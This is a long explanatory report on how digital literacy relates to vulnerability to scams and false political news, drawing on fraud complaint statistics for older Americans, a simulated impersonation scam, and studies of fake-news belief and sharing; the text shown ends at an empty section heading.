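# Digital literacy and who AI can deceive or exploit

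## What digital literacy is and how harm from deception is measured

Digital literacy is the set of skills a person needs to use digital devices and services and to judge what they find or receive through them. These skills range from opening a second browser tab to working out whether a text message that appears to come from a bank is genuine. Sociologists, librarians and political scientists all study digital literacy, partly under other names ("internet skills", "media literacy"), and they have never agreed on one definition or test.

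ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, are now online. Digital skills are less widespread than internet access. In the European Union, 93% of people use the internet every week, but 40% lack basic digital skills, according to *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

The harm a scam does depends on a person's skill, but also on whether the fraudster reaches them, whether they have anything to lose, and whether a bank refunds the loss. Many people suppose that scams, rumours and false news do most of their damage among the less skilled, and that artificial intelligence (AI), which can write a fluent letter or keep up a friendly conversation at very little cost, will make this worse. This is reasonable but may be wrong. Evidence is needed to show how much of the harm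 literacy explains, and the answer depends a good deal on how literacy and harm are defined.

### The parts of digital literacy and its neighbours

The most basic part of digital literacy is operating a device, such as installing an app, changing a setting or moving between two screens. Another part is finding information, which means choosing search words and picking among the results. A third is judging sources, which means deciding whether to believe a website, a forwarded video or a caller. Digital literacy also includes some knowledge of how online services make money and how frauds usually work, for instance that a stranger who insists on payment by gift card is almost certainly a thief.

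The parts of digital literacy depend on each other. Checking a claim in a second tab requires knowing how to open one, and spotting a phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender to extract passwords or money) takes some familiarity with how email works. But people can have some of these parts without the others. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in April 2018, he had to explain to Orrin Hatch, a lawyer who had been a senator for four decades, how Facebook made money: "Senator, we run ads." A teenager who edits video on a phone may never have wondered about it either.

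Studies often use general or financial literacy as a stand-in for digital literacy. General literacy, the ability to read and reason with text, is useful online, but a good reader may not know what can be learned from a web address. Financial literacy is knowledge about money, which surveys usually test with a few questions on inflation, compound interest and spreading risk. It helps people choose a pension, but it helps much less when a caller pretends to be a police officer, because recognizing that deception takes no arithmetic.

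AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, and how to judge and check their output. How much people use AI is a poor measure of it. Eurostat found that 65% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 used generative AI tools in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, but a heavy user may still believe whatever the tool produces. The EU wants 80% of its people to have basic digital skills by 2030. Misheva (2026) points out in *State of the Digital Decade 2026* that governments set this goal before AI became widespread, so people may lack the skills they need even if the goal is met.

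Age and schooling are the crudest stand-ins for digital literacy, and surveys routinely record them. If people over 70 do worse at some online task, the reason may be lack of skill, but it may also be loneliness, failing eyesight or failing memory. A researcher who recorded only age cannot tell which.

### Measuring skill

The most direct way to measure digital literacy is to watch people use the web, but it is also the slowest. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai did this for work published in 2001, sitting behind people as they searched. They differed widely in what they could find and how long it took. Hargittai later built a questionnaire for large surveys and checked it against what she had observed. In its current form, people rate from one to five their familiarity with 21 terms, including "wiki", "hashtag", "spyware" and "phishing".

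Other questionnaires ask people about their own habits and confidence. The "power user" scale has 12 statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Using information technology makes it easier to do my work." An overconfident person can score well on this scale, a problem that performance tests avoid by setting a task with a right answer.

Political scientists in the United States tried versions of all three on five very different groups: 83 technology company employees, 18 people taking beginners' computer classes at public libraries in Princeton and Brooklyn, 451 people who responded to a Facebook advertisement, 503 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small paid online tasks where academics often recruit), and a national panel of 2,146 people. The performance test asked people to look up the prime minister of Croatia, the capital of Malawi and the only US national park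 whose name begins with T. Google showed the first two answers in a box above the search results, and on those questions the technology workers did best and the library students worst. Finding the park took a cleverer search, and only the technology workers stood out from the other groups on that question.

The measures disagree partly because each is best at distinguishing people at a different skill level. The power-user scale separates experts from everyone else but barely distinguishes one beginner from another, so the researchers wrote a further scale of five questions for people with low skills. A list of internet terms also becomes outdated as new terms appear and old ones become universally known. The beginner scale is probably the better choice for studying scam victims, but it would be no use for studying who can detect automated accounts on social media.

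The choice of people mattered even more than the choice of questions. On the internet-terms questionnaire, only 1.4% of the Mechanical Turk workers scored below 2.5 out of five, compared with 5.8% of the national panel and three of the 18 library pupils. Mechanical Turk is hard to navigate, so people with low skills rarely get in. This also distorts the apparent relationship between age and skill. In the national panel, skill fell steadily as age rose, but on Mechanical Turk the average 70-year-old scored as well as the average 20-year-old, because the 70-year-olds who earn money there are unusually skilled for their age.

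This problem also affects research on AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested a chatbot's influence on 10,101 people recruited through crowd-working platforms. Platforms differ, and the national panel above, which also came from an online marketplace, did include some people with weak skills. Still, if an experiment on such a platform finds that literacy makes no difference, one possible reason is that hardly anyone in it lacked literacy.

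### How unevenly the skills are spread

Statistical offices cannot observe millions of people directly, so they measure digital skills by counting activities. Eurostat and ITU ask whether a person has recently done things such as sending email, using a spreadsheet, checking a fact or managing access to personal data. Anyone who has done at least one activity in each of five areas (information, communication, content creation, problem solving and safety) counts as having basic skills. ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025) explains that activities are used because people's ratings of their own ability are subjective. Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) says the result is only a proxy.

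This measure of basic digital skills is a rather loose one for studying deception. A person who checked a story once gets credit even if they reached the wrong conclusion, while someone who judges strangers' messages well falls below the basic level if they have never made a document. *One in three people lack digital skills* (Guilloton, 2026) found that 34% of people aged 16 to 74 in France were offline or lacked a basic skill in at least one area, but almost all internet users communicated well online and most searched well. The skills they lacked were in using software and managing data. The 40% of Europeans without basic skills is therefore not the share who would give a stranger their password.

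Subject to that caution, the gaps are large. *Bulgaria, Romania lag EU peers on digital skills, Eurostat data shows* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that 84% of people in the Netherlands and 31.8% in Romania had at least basic skills in 2025. The gap by education is about as wide. In 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown, Eurostat put the share at 80% for Europeans with high formal education and 34% for those with little or none, though this gap was 66 percentage points in Portugal and 12 in Estonia. By age, the share ranged from 70% among those under 35 to 28% among those aged 65 to 74.

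Differences between countries in basic digital skills can outweigh differences between age groups. Almost 70% of Dutch people aged 55 to 74 have basic skills, according to Euronews (2025), compared with 53.3% of Romanians aged 16 to 24, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026).

Sex makes a smaller difference. Among Europeans under 45, women do slightly better than men, but from 45 men do better, and their lead grows with age. Worldwide, the larger gap is in access, with 79% of men and 74% of women using the internet. In the countries with data, ITU (2025) found no clear difference in skill between men and women who are online.

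Only eight countries gave ITU figures for overall skill, and the share of internet users with basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%. Poor countries tend to have fewer people online, and those who are online tend to have weaker skills in areas other than communication. Education was again the strongest predictor. ITU adds that less educated users' weak safety skills indicate that they are often more vulnerable to scams. This is the usual literacy explanation, and ITU infers it from data on skills rather than a count of victims.

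The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults' skills directly instead of relying on self-report, but its tests measure something broader than digital literacy. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that across 31 countries and economies in 2023, an average of 18% of adults lacked even the most basic proficiency in any of the three skills tested (literacy, numeracy and problem solving). The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* found that education mattered more than age in reading, too.

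Young people can't be counted on to close the gap either. In the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026), almost two-thirds of 15-year-olds reached the expected level in solving problems with digital tools, but only half did so while also having basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. Reading scores have fallen steeply since 2022, and the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* highlights evaluating information as one of the skills in decline. In the same tests, 46% of students said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The share of EU adults with basic digital skills rose slowly, from 54% in 2021 to 60% in 2025, and Misheva reports a projection that the EU will reach its 80% target in 2037, seven years late.

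### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Much of it is harmless or good, such as a doctor showing a smoker the figures on lung cancer. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. A betting app that sends a bonus offer at two in the morning, minutes after a heavy loss, manipulates the gambler even if the offer is true. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as when a caller falsely claims to work in the bank's fraud department. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

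Digital literacy could give people some defence against the caller, because someone who knows how to check a claim may discover that it is false. The same skill would not help with the betting offer, because the offer contains nothing to check.

Definitions of harm also differ on when it begins. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the target's deliberation, and that "outcome harm" follows only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Counting process harm makes sense for a developer testing a model before release, when there are no victims yet, but finding out who suffers most requires counting outcome harm.

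### Exposure, susceptibility, loss and recovery

Harm from deception builds up in four stages. Exposure is how often a person meets attempts to deceive them. Susceptibility is the chance that they believe or comply with an attempt once they meet it. Loss is what a successful deception costs them, in money or otherwise, and recovery is how much of that they get back from refunds, courts, family or the platform. Together they give a simple formula:

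*expected yearly harm = attempts met × chance of success × loss per success × share not recovered*

Because the terms multiply, someone who is half as easy to fool as another person but meets twice as many attempts faces the same expected harm, other things being equal. Digital literacy acts most directly on the second term. If a bank refunds every victim in full, its customers suffer no financial harm, however gullible they are.

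The formula is a simple accounting tool, and it leaves things out. It treats all attempts as equally convincing. It yields an average, which hides the difference between a thousand people losing €50 and one person losing a house, so losses need to be reported both in absolute terms and relative to what the victim owns. The stages also affect one another. A person who gives their details to one fraudster may hear from others, because criminals sell such details. And when a false rumour gets somebody killed, no recovery is possible.

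Fraud figures rarely measure each stage separately. People complain to the authorities only if they encountered an attempt, fell for it, noticed, and were willing to report it. Surveys of the general public partly avoid the reliance on willingness to report. Office of Justice Programs' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, for example, estimated from a survey that about 3 million adults, or 1.25% of adults, had been victims of financial fraud. But that estimate still combines how often people encounter fraud with how likely they are to fall for it.

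*Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* describes how the China Household Finance Survey asked about fraud in 2015. Interviewers first asked whether the household had encountered fraud in the past year through telephone, text message, social app, phishing or an acquaintance. They asked whether it had lost money only if the household said yes.

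Measuring exposure to fraud separately from victimization once exposed can change conclusions about who is vulnerable. In *Understanding Aging and Consumer Fraud Victimization in the Chinese Context*, Fan and Yu used nationally representative Chinese data and found that people aged 75 and over were less exposed to fraud than younger people, while those aged 65 to 74 were about equally exposed. Once exposed, both older groups were significantly more likely to become victims. This greater susceptibility outweighed the lower exposure, so older people in China were more likely to be victims overall. Most surveys elsewhere had found fewer victims among older people, which could happen even with the same susceptibility if their exposure were low enough.

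The same trait can raise people's exposure to fraud and lower their chance of falling for it, or do the reverse, because the fraudster mostly decides whom to contact and the target decides how to respond. For example, people who bank, shop and chat online all day gain skill, but they also leave their email address in many places and meet more fraud attempts. Among European internet users aged 65 to 74, 39% do no online banking, so fraudsters cannot trick them into revealing an online-banking password. Chinese survey data link low income, little education and rural residence to less exposure to fraud but a higher rate of victimization among those exposed. If people in these groups gain access to bank accounts and smartphones, their exposure may rise well before their skill does.

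Financial knowledge does not reliably protect people at the second stage. In the Chinese data, people who knew more about finance encountered more fraud and, once exposed, lost money more often. *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)* used a survey of 6,207 people in Spain, conducted in 2016 and 2017, and found that the financially knowledgeable reported more fraudulent emails and were no less likely to be victims. The Spanish result is weaker evidence than it looks, because victims were defined as people whose card or account somebody had used without permission, which can happen through a stolen card number and no mistake by the owner. The result therefore does not show whether knowledge helps against authorised payment fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment.

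Another problem with every survey of this kind is that people can report only the attempts they recognised. Just 7.7% of the Spanish sample recalled a fraudulent email in two years, which seems far too low; presumably many deleted such messages unread or took them for ordinary advertising. If digitally skilled people recognise more attempts, they will look more exposed than they are, and unskilled people will look less exposed. Unskilled people will also look more susceptible than they are, because their losses are divided by too few attempts. Part of the contrast in the Chinese data could come from this, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending the fake messages themselves, so that they know who received what, but then they don't learn whom real fraudsters target.

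## Online fraud against older Americans

Evidence on fraud against older Americans comes from government agencies, which collect hundreds of thousands of complaints a year about real frauds, and from researchers in Chicago who have posed as fraudsters. Neither source measured digital literacy directly, but together they allow a fair test of how much of this fraud it could explain.

### Fewer losses, but larger ones

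The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of consumer complaints and reports to Congress each year on those from older adults. In 2024, people who gave their age as 60 or over filed 421,031 fraud reports, about 74% of which involved no financial loss. After adjusting for population size, the FTC (2025) found that older adults filed many more no-loss reports than people aged 18 to 59, but fewer reports of losing money.

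Older people who lost money to fraud typically lost more than younger people. The median loss was $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group. The median for people aged 80 and over has kept rising, from $1,450 in 2023, according to the FTC, to $2,000 in 2025, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026).

A small share of very large losses accounts for most of the money older Americans report losing to fraud. They reported about 123,000 losses in 2025, totalling just over $3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*), or about $24,000 on average. Only 6% of the losses exceeded $100,000, but they made up 70% of the total. There were 6,769 of these large losses, up from 1,136 in 2020 (Inland News Today, 2026, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans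 hit $3 billion in 2025*). The number of losses under $10,000 grew much more slowly, by 39% between 2020 and 2024. A theory that correctly explains why most victims fall for scams could therefore fail to explain most of the money lost.

The types of fraud also differ by age. In 2024 older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which a scammer uses a pop-up or phone call to claim that the person's computer has a fault, then charges to fix it. They were nearly three times as likely to report a loss to a fake prize or lottery, 39% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam, and 36% more likely to report a loss to a government impersonator. Younger adults more often reported losses to online shopping fraud, fake jobs and investment schemes. Even so, older adults lost more money to investment fraud than to any other type.

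The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center keeps a separate count. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over, with losses of $7.748 billion. Complaints rose by 37% from the previous year and losses by 59%, according to the report. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* mistakenly gives 37% as the rise in losses, while AARP, an organisation for older Americans, correctly puts it at about 60%.

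Phishing accounted for nearly half of the additional complaints, and investment fraud for more than half of the additional losses. Phishing complaints more than doubled to 48,064 but cost victims only $77 million, while investment fraud losses rose from $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Only 3,143 of the complaints mentioned AI. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some victims twice, because some complain to both agencies.

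The FBI's figures for 2025 by age are below. The last column divides losses by complaints, including complaints with no loss.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

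### What complaints cannot show

The average loss rises with every decade of age from the twenties onwards, so the cause must start long before old age. Savings are the obvious possible cause, since they also build up over a working life. The mix of crimes changes with age too, but older people also lost more within a single crime, sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim. People in their twenties filed the most sextortion complaints, 22,061, and lost about $330 each, while the 6,121 complainants aged 60 and over lost about $2,400 each, most likely because they could pay more.

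Novak notes that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth. But neither agency publishes the share of their savings that victims lost, so the figures cannot show whether older people lose a larger share of what they own.

The FBI's complaint counts are also hard to compare across age groups, because the oldest group spans 30 years or more and each of the others spans ten. The oldest group would have the most complaints even if a 70-year-old were no more likely to complain than a 40-year-old. The FBI and the FTC also let people leave out their age, and more than half of the fraud reports in the FTC's 2025 data didn't include one.

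Most fraud victims never complain to the authorities. The economist Devesh Raval compared records from nine FTC cases against fraudulent businesses with the complaints database. Only 2% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. If those rates hold for every loss, older Americans lost $81.5 billion in 2024. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, the figure is $10.1 billion. The FTC's range for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. The range is wide because very large losses account for most of the money lost, and none of the nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000.

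It is also unclear why older adults report fewer losses. The FTC suggests that they may be better at avoiding losses when they encounter fraud, or more inclined to report frauds that failed. The second reason would explain their many no-loss reports but not the low number of losses. Some older victims may be too ashamed to complain or may not have noticed the fraud, and many older adults shop less online.

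Digital skill affects who appears in the FTC's complaint database. When the FTC made its complaint website easier to use, complaints rose, and two economists found the largest increase among older adults. Part of that increase may come from older people who had previously left their age blank. But if the old website kept out people with weak digital skills, the complaints missed some of the victims most relevant to the literacy explanation.

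Relatives and carers report a little of the fraud that older victims do not report themselves. They filed about 16% of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any other age group, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. The median may be this high because people who cannot report for themselves lose more, or because families report only large losses.

### The fictitious agency

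To avoid the problem of under-reporting, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a simulated scam for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They invented an agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people in its name in late 2021. Each person got two letters about a possible breach of their account. The 223 people with an email address on file also got two emails, and a live agent tried to telephone everyone twice. The agent said there was suspicious activity on a file connected with the person's Social Security and Medicare (the US public pension and the health insurance for older people), asked whether they had authorised it, and requested personal information.

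The participants came from a long-running study of ageing around Chicago. Their average age was 86, 78% were women and 92% were White. They had an average of 16 years of education, which usually means a college degree, so they poorly represent people with little schooling, as well as Americans in their sixties. An ethics board allowed the researchers to deceive participants without first asking for their consent, provided they explained the deception afterwards.

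The team found that 106 people, or 16.4%, engaged with the agent without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of these gave personal information. Close to 5% of the whole sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Another 97 people spoke to the agent but were suspicious and gave no information. The remaining 441, or 68.5%, did not engage.

The 68.5% neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter, so they shouldn't be counted as having resisted the scam. Some may screen their calls deliberately, and others may just have been out. Only 203 people spoke to the agent, and just over half of them went along with the scam. Of the 17 who called the agency themselves, 12 did so.

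The measure of compliance was fairly loose because it included people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which is a natural answer to someone who seems to be an official. The stricter figure is the 12% of the sample who shared personal information. But Yu and colleagues think their estimates are low, because real criminals use the names of real agencies.

The people who went along scored lower than the sceptics on a test of financial literacy, at 73% compared with 80%. They were also less aware of scams, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and more likely to have dementia, at 14% compared with 4%. The groups did not differ reliably in age, income, education, depression, loneliness, number of social contacts or trust in other people. If anything, the people who went along had slightly more education.

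Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 82 people who had dementia. Those who went along still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in financial literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant. Dementia may therefore explain part of the link with financial literacy, since it makes people worse at both arithmetic and judging callers. The smaller sample would also have made any real difference harder to detect.

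### How far literacy explains the pattern

The link with scam awareness is the best evidence for the literacy explanation. Knowing how frauds usually work is part of digital literacy, and in the Chicago experiment it was the trait that most consistently distinguished people who complied from those who did not. The researchers measured it before observing how people responded, so the result does not depend on victims' memories. But the difference was modest, and the researchers did not assign people to know more or less about scams, so another trait could explain it.

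The tech support figures also point towards digital literacy. In one scheme that the FTC took to court, pop-ups warned people about their computers and offered a free scan, which reported faults whatever the computer's condition. The sellers then charged for software to repair them. Someone who knows that a web page cannot diagnose their computer would close the window. In 2025 the FTC sent 736,375 refunds, averaging about $35, to people who had paid. An even clearer case is a business coaching scheme whose sellers often marketed its services, including website design, to older adults who did not own a computer.

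Younger adults fall for fake shops, job offers and investment schemes more often than older adults, even though they have better digital skills on average. They probably encounter more of these frauds because they shop and look for work online more, and their skill doesn't make up for the extra exposure. In one set of interviews, the 19 fraud victims were well educated and had strong computer skills. Interviews with only victims can't establish whether skill lowers the odds of being defrauded, because they leave out skilled people who avoided fraud, but they do show that skill alone isn't enough to prevent it.

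Improving older people's well-being may protect them from scams more than improving their literacy. In *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, DeLiema and Sur (2022) used repeated measurements from the same Chicago study of ageing to simulate the effects over seven years of raising either well-being or literacy by 10%, 50% or 100%. In the simulation, raising well-being reduced susceptibility to scams more than raising literacy did, and even a 10% rise in well-being helped. Both changes helped slightly more among people without a college education and those with household incomes below $30,000.

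This is weaker evidence against digital literacy than it appears. The literacy in the simulation was knowledge of health and finance, not of computers. The simulation's results also depend on the links in the data being causal, and nobody knows whether a 10% rise in well-being is as easy to achieve as a 10% rise in literacy. When the fictitious agency called people from the same study, those who complied had almost the same well-being as those who did not.

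The two results may be compatible. The agency's call was a single conversation about paperwork, so the experiment would not detect vulnerability to romance scams, which offer company, often for months. Unhappy or lonely people have more reason to want that company. Novak describes a woman in her seventies in Michigan who lost $175,000 to a man pretending to be the actor Johnny Depp.

*Empowerment or Exposure* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that digital skill could make older people easier to deceive. The study used a 2022 national survey in China covering 1,583 people aged 60 and over. Those who were better at digital tasks, such as finding information, creating content and paying by phone, said they trusted strangers more. Mobile payment and problem-solving had the strongest links with trust, and neither well-being nor a feeling that platforms were secure explained the connection.

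Gao and colleagues call this trust a vulnerability, but they did not measure whether anybody lost money. Their survey data come from a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that trusting people are quicker to take up mobile payments. In Chicago, trust in other people made no detectable difference to who went along with the fictitious agency. Gao's study gives a reason to doubt that teaching older people to use apps will also teach them to be wary, but it is not good evidence that such teaching harms them.

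### Skill, isolation, cognition and savings at each stage

Digital skill seems to affect how fraud reaches older people more than whether it does. In 2024 older adults lost more to fraud that began on social media than to fraud that began any other way, and those losses had risen almost ninefold since 2020. Among people aged 80 and over, phone calls came first by a wide margin. People who stay off social media avoid the fraud that begins there, but they can still be defrauded by phone, and the median loss to phone fraud was $2,210, compared with $650 for fraud that began on social media.

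In Chicago, people with dementia were less likely to speak to the fictitious agency, but more likely to go along with it if they did. Of the 82 people with dementia, 77% never spoke to the agency, compared with 67% of the others. Of the 19 who did, 15 (79%) went along, compared with 49% of the others who spoke to it. These numbers are small, but they fit the Chinese finding that older people can meet fewer frauds and still be more likely to fall for the ones they meet.

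At the second stage, the useful skill is specific knowledge of scams. General schooling did not help in Chicago, and using a computer well is a different ability. People also have to be able to use that knowledge at the right moment. FTC staff call older people who have lost money to criminals posing as the agency, and these victims often say that threats of legal action made them act before they could think or ask anyone. A person who knows how to look up an agency's number may not do it while a supposed federal agent is threatening them.

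The evidence is mixed on whether isolation makes older people more vulnerable to online fraud, though having somebody to ask should help. Loneliness made no difference in the Chicago experiment. But fraudsters act as though isolation helps them, since they try to cut people off from their families. The scammer posing as Johnny Depp told the woman in Michigan to keep her payments secret from her family.

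Once somebody believes the fraudster, the size of the loss depends mostly on how much they have saved. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, the average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $25,000 for people in their twenties and $202,000 for people aged 60 and over. Not knowing how to buy cryptocurrency does little to limit the loss, because fraudsters direct people to machines that accept cash and convert it. People aged 60 and over reported $257 million of the $389 million lost through such machines that year. Isolation probably affects the size of the loss more than it affects whether somebody believes the fraudster, because a fraud that takes money in instalments continues until somebody notices.

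Recovering stolen money depends heavily on reporting the fraud quickly. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 cases involving $651.5 million, and they froze $469 million. One older person wired $49,500 after a pop-up gave a false number for Microsoft's help desk. The person reported it quickly, and the bank froze the full amount. Someone whose skill failed at the second stage may still have enough to recognise the fraud within hours and find the right place to report it. But looking for help online is also risky. In 2025 the FBI received 2,529 complaints from people aged 60 and over about firms or officials who falsely offered to get their money back.

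If the payment is not frozen and the bank does not refund it, a younger victim may be able to earn the money back, but few people in their eighties can.

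## Older Americans and false political news

Researchers have also focused on older Americans when studying false political news. An invented story about a candidate rarely costs the reader money, so these studies measure what people believe, which sites they visit and what they share with friends. Believing, visiting and sharing are quite different, and much of the dispute about older Americans comes from treating them as the same.

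### The 2016 finding

The debate began with Facebook data from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) surveyed 3,500 Americans and asked those on Facebook for temporary access to their profiles. They linked 1,191 profiles to survey answers and counted how often each person had posted links to 21 fake-news sites, most of them favourable to Donald Trump. People over 65 posted nearly seven times as many of these links as people under 30 when the researchers controlled for ideology, education and the total number of links each person posted. The age gap also remained when they controlled for party. Sex, race, income and education predicted very little.

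The sevenfold estimate is rough. The standard error gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 29 times, and with a different list of sites the ratio was between three and four. Sharing was rare at every age. Only 8.5% of these users had posted at least one such link, and four people had posted more than ten. NewsLab reports that 11% of people over 65 and 3% of people under 30 had posted at least one.

Guess and colleagues could not see users' news feeds, so older users may have shared more fake news than younger ones only because they saw more of it. In *Who was most likely to share fake news in 2016?*, Guess and Nagler (2019) warned that the age difference in sharing might not last because Facebook had begun to act against fake news sites, but other researchers found it again in 2020.

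Guess and colleagues suggested two explanations. Americans now in their sixties and older may lack the digital literacy to judge online news, or failing memory may make a familiar falsehood feel true. Brashier and Schacter (2020), in *Aging in an Era of Fake News*, argued that cognitive decline could not be the whole explanation. Older people do forget where they learned something, but they also have decades of knowledge to check a claim against. Brashier and Schacter also pointed to social changes. Older people tend to be more trusting, are worse at detecting lies and put less weight on accuracy when they talk to others. They are also relatively new to the internet. Of these explanations, a course could address the lack of digital literacy, and Moore and Hancock (2022) evaluated one in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*.

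Cognitive decline probably matters only at the highest ages. *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic* (Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared people aged 18 to 35 with people aged 61 to 87 and found the two groups about equally good at detecting fake news. Only the "oldest old" did worse, according to ScienceDaily's *Aging and fake news*. The people the fictitious agency telephoned in Chicago were 86 on average, so they may have had a degree of cognitive decline that most people over 60 do not yet have.

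### Literacy predicts belief better than sharing

If digital literacy explains the 2016 finding, people with more of it should believe and share fewer false stories. *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments* (Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested both predictions on 1,341 American users of Facebook or Twitter in 2020. Some saw 25 headlines about Covid-19, and the rest saw 24 about politics. The researchers randomly assigned each person to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

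They measured digital literacy with a short version of the internet-terms questionnaire, which had six terms and four statements about using technology, and with a single question about how Facebook decides which stories to show. The right answer is that a computer works out what might interest the user. Someone who thinks journalists pick the stories has a reason to trust what Facebook shows.

People who scored higher on either measure were better at telling true items from false ones, an ability called discernment. Sirlin and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the share of false headlines a person rated as accurate from the share of true ones, so someone who rated 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones as accurate would score 0.4. The link between literacy and discernment was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for both topics. It was about as strong as the link with analytic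 thinking, and a little weaker than the link with knowing how news organisations work. An earlier study that Sirlin and colleagues cite found no link between knowing internet terms and identifying fake news, so the evidence is mixed even on belief.

Neither literacy measure reliably predicted what people would share. Participants were willing to share 40.3% of the true headlines and 36.4% of the false ones, so they barely distinguished between them. Sirlin and colleagues think most people don't consider whether a story is true when deciding whether to share it. If so, people who are able to spot a false story can still share it because they don't use that skill.

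This null result is less certain than the result on belief. Familiarity with internet terms was weakly linked to better choices about what to share. The link fell just short of statistical significance, but became clear when the researchers left out people who never share political news. They reasonably discount this as one positive result among many tests, but people who share political news are the ones who matter here. The sharing was also hypothetical. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of vaccine rumours in six African countries, found that people shared far less than they had said they would. It also classed about two-thirds of the sharing as accidental, which leaves more room for skill to help.

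In the survey, older participants knew slightly fewer internet terms but considerably more about how news is made. Their news knowledge predicted discernment better than their knowledge of internet terms did, and it was the only measured trait associated with sharing a larger proportion of true stories. Low digital literacy may therefore do less harm to older people than to young people who know little about the news.

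### The case for partisanship

Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans’ engagement with dubious political news*, argued that researchers had overemphasised digital literacy. They reanalysed three surveys from around the 2018 congressional elections, with 9,944 respondents, about 4,500 of whom had let the polling company record their web browsing. The surveys covered both behaviour and judgment for the same people, whereas earlier studies had measured only one or the other.

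The browsing data matched the earlier pattern. In each survey, between 6% and 10% of people visited a dubious news site, and people over 60 were about five percentage points more likely to do so than people under 30. Older people also read more mainstream news, but dubious sites made up a larger share of their news visits, so reading more news overall can't fully explain the difference.

The headline ratings did not match it. On a four-point accuracy scale, people over 60 rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than people under 30 did, but they also rated mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower. Older people were therefore more cautious about headlines in general, but no better or worse at telling true from false. However, st.network's *Why do our parents believe fake news* describes a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which older adults were better at this than younger ones.

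Party loyalty did affect older people's judgment more than younger people's. When a false headline favoured their own party, people under 30 rated it 0.48 points higher and people over 60 rated it 0.63 points higher. For hyperpartisan headlines, which heavily slant real events but which fact-checkers have not rated false, the increases were 0.48 points for people under 30 and 0.86 for people over 60. People over 60 were also worse than people under 30 at telling hyperpartisan headlines from mainstream ones.

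Lyons and colleagues had no measure of digital literacy, so they tested the literacy explanation indirectly. In the third survey, a random half of the people read ten tips for spotting false news before rating the headlines. The tips improved discernment overall, but people over 60 gained no more than people under 30. Lyons and colleagues reason that older people would have gained more if they lacked digital literacy. This is a weak test, because people with very little skill may be the least able to use the tips. Telling a slanted site from a mainstream one is also part of digital literacy, so the hyperpartisan result could support the literacy explanation.

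Lyons and colleagues showed that older people are more partisan and judge headlines in a more partisan way. They did not show that this is why older people visit dubious sites, so that explanation is also an inference.

Newer work supports the link between age and partisan judgment. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, studied 1,716 Americans and 697 Brazilians around their countries' 2022 elections. Age predicted partisan bias both in what people said they would share and in what they thought accurate, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. It did not robustly predict discernment in either. Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, adds that older people have smaller and more like-minded social networks, whose members reward them for sharing stories that suit their side. In a lecture, Lyons accepted that digital literacy falls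 with age but said that news literacy rises (Harvard Gazette, *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?*, 2026).

### An experiment with an invented story

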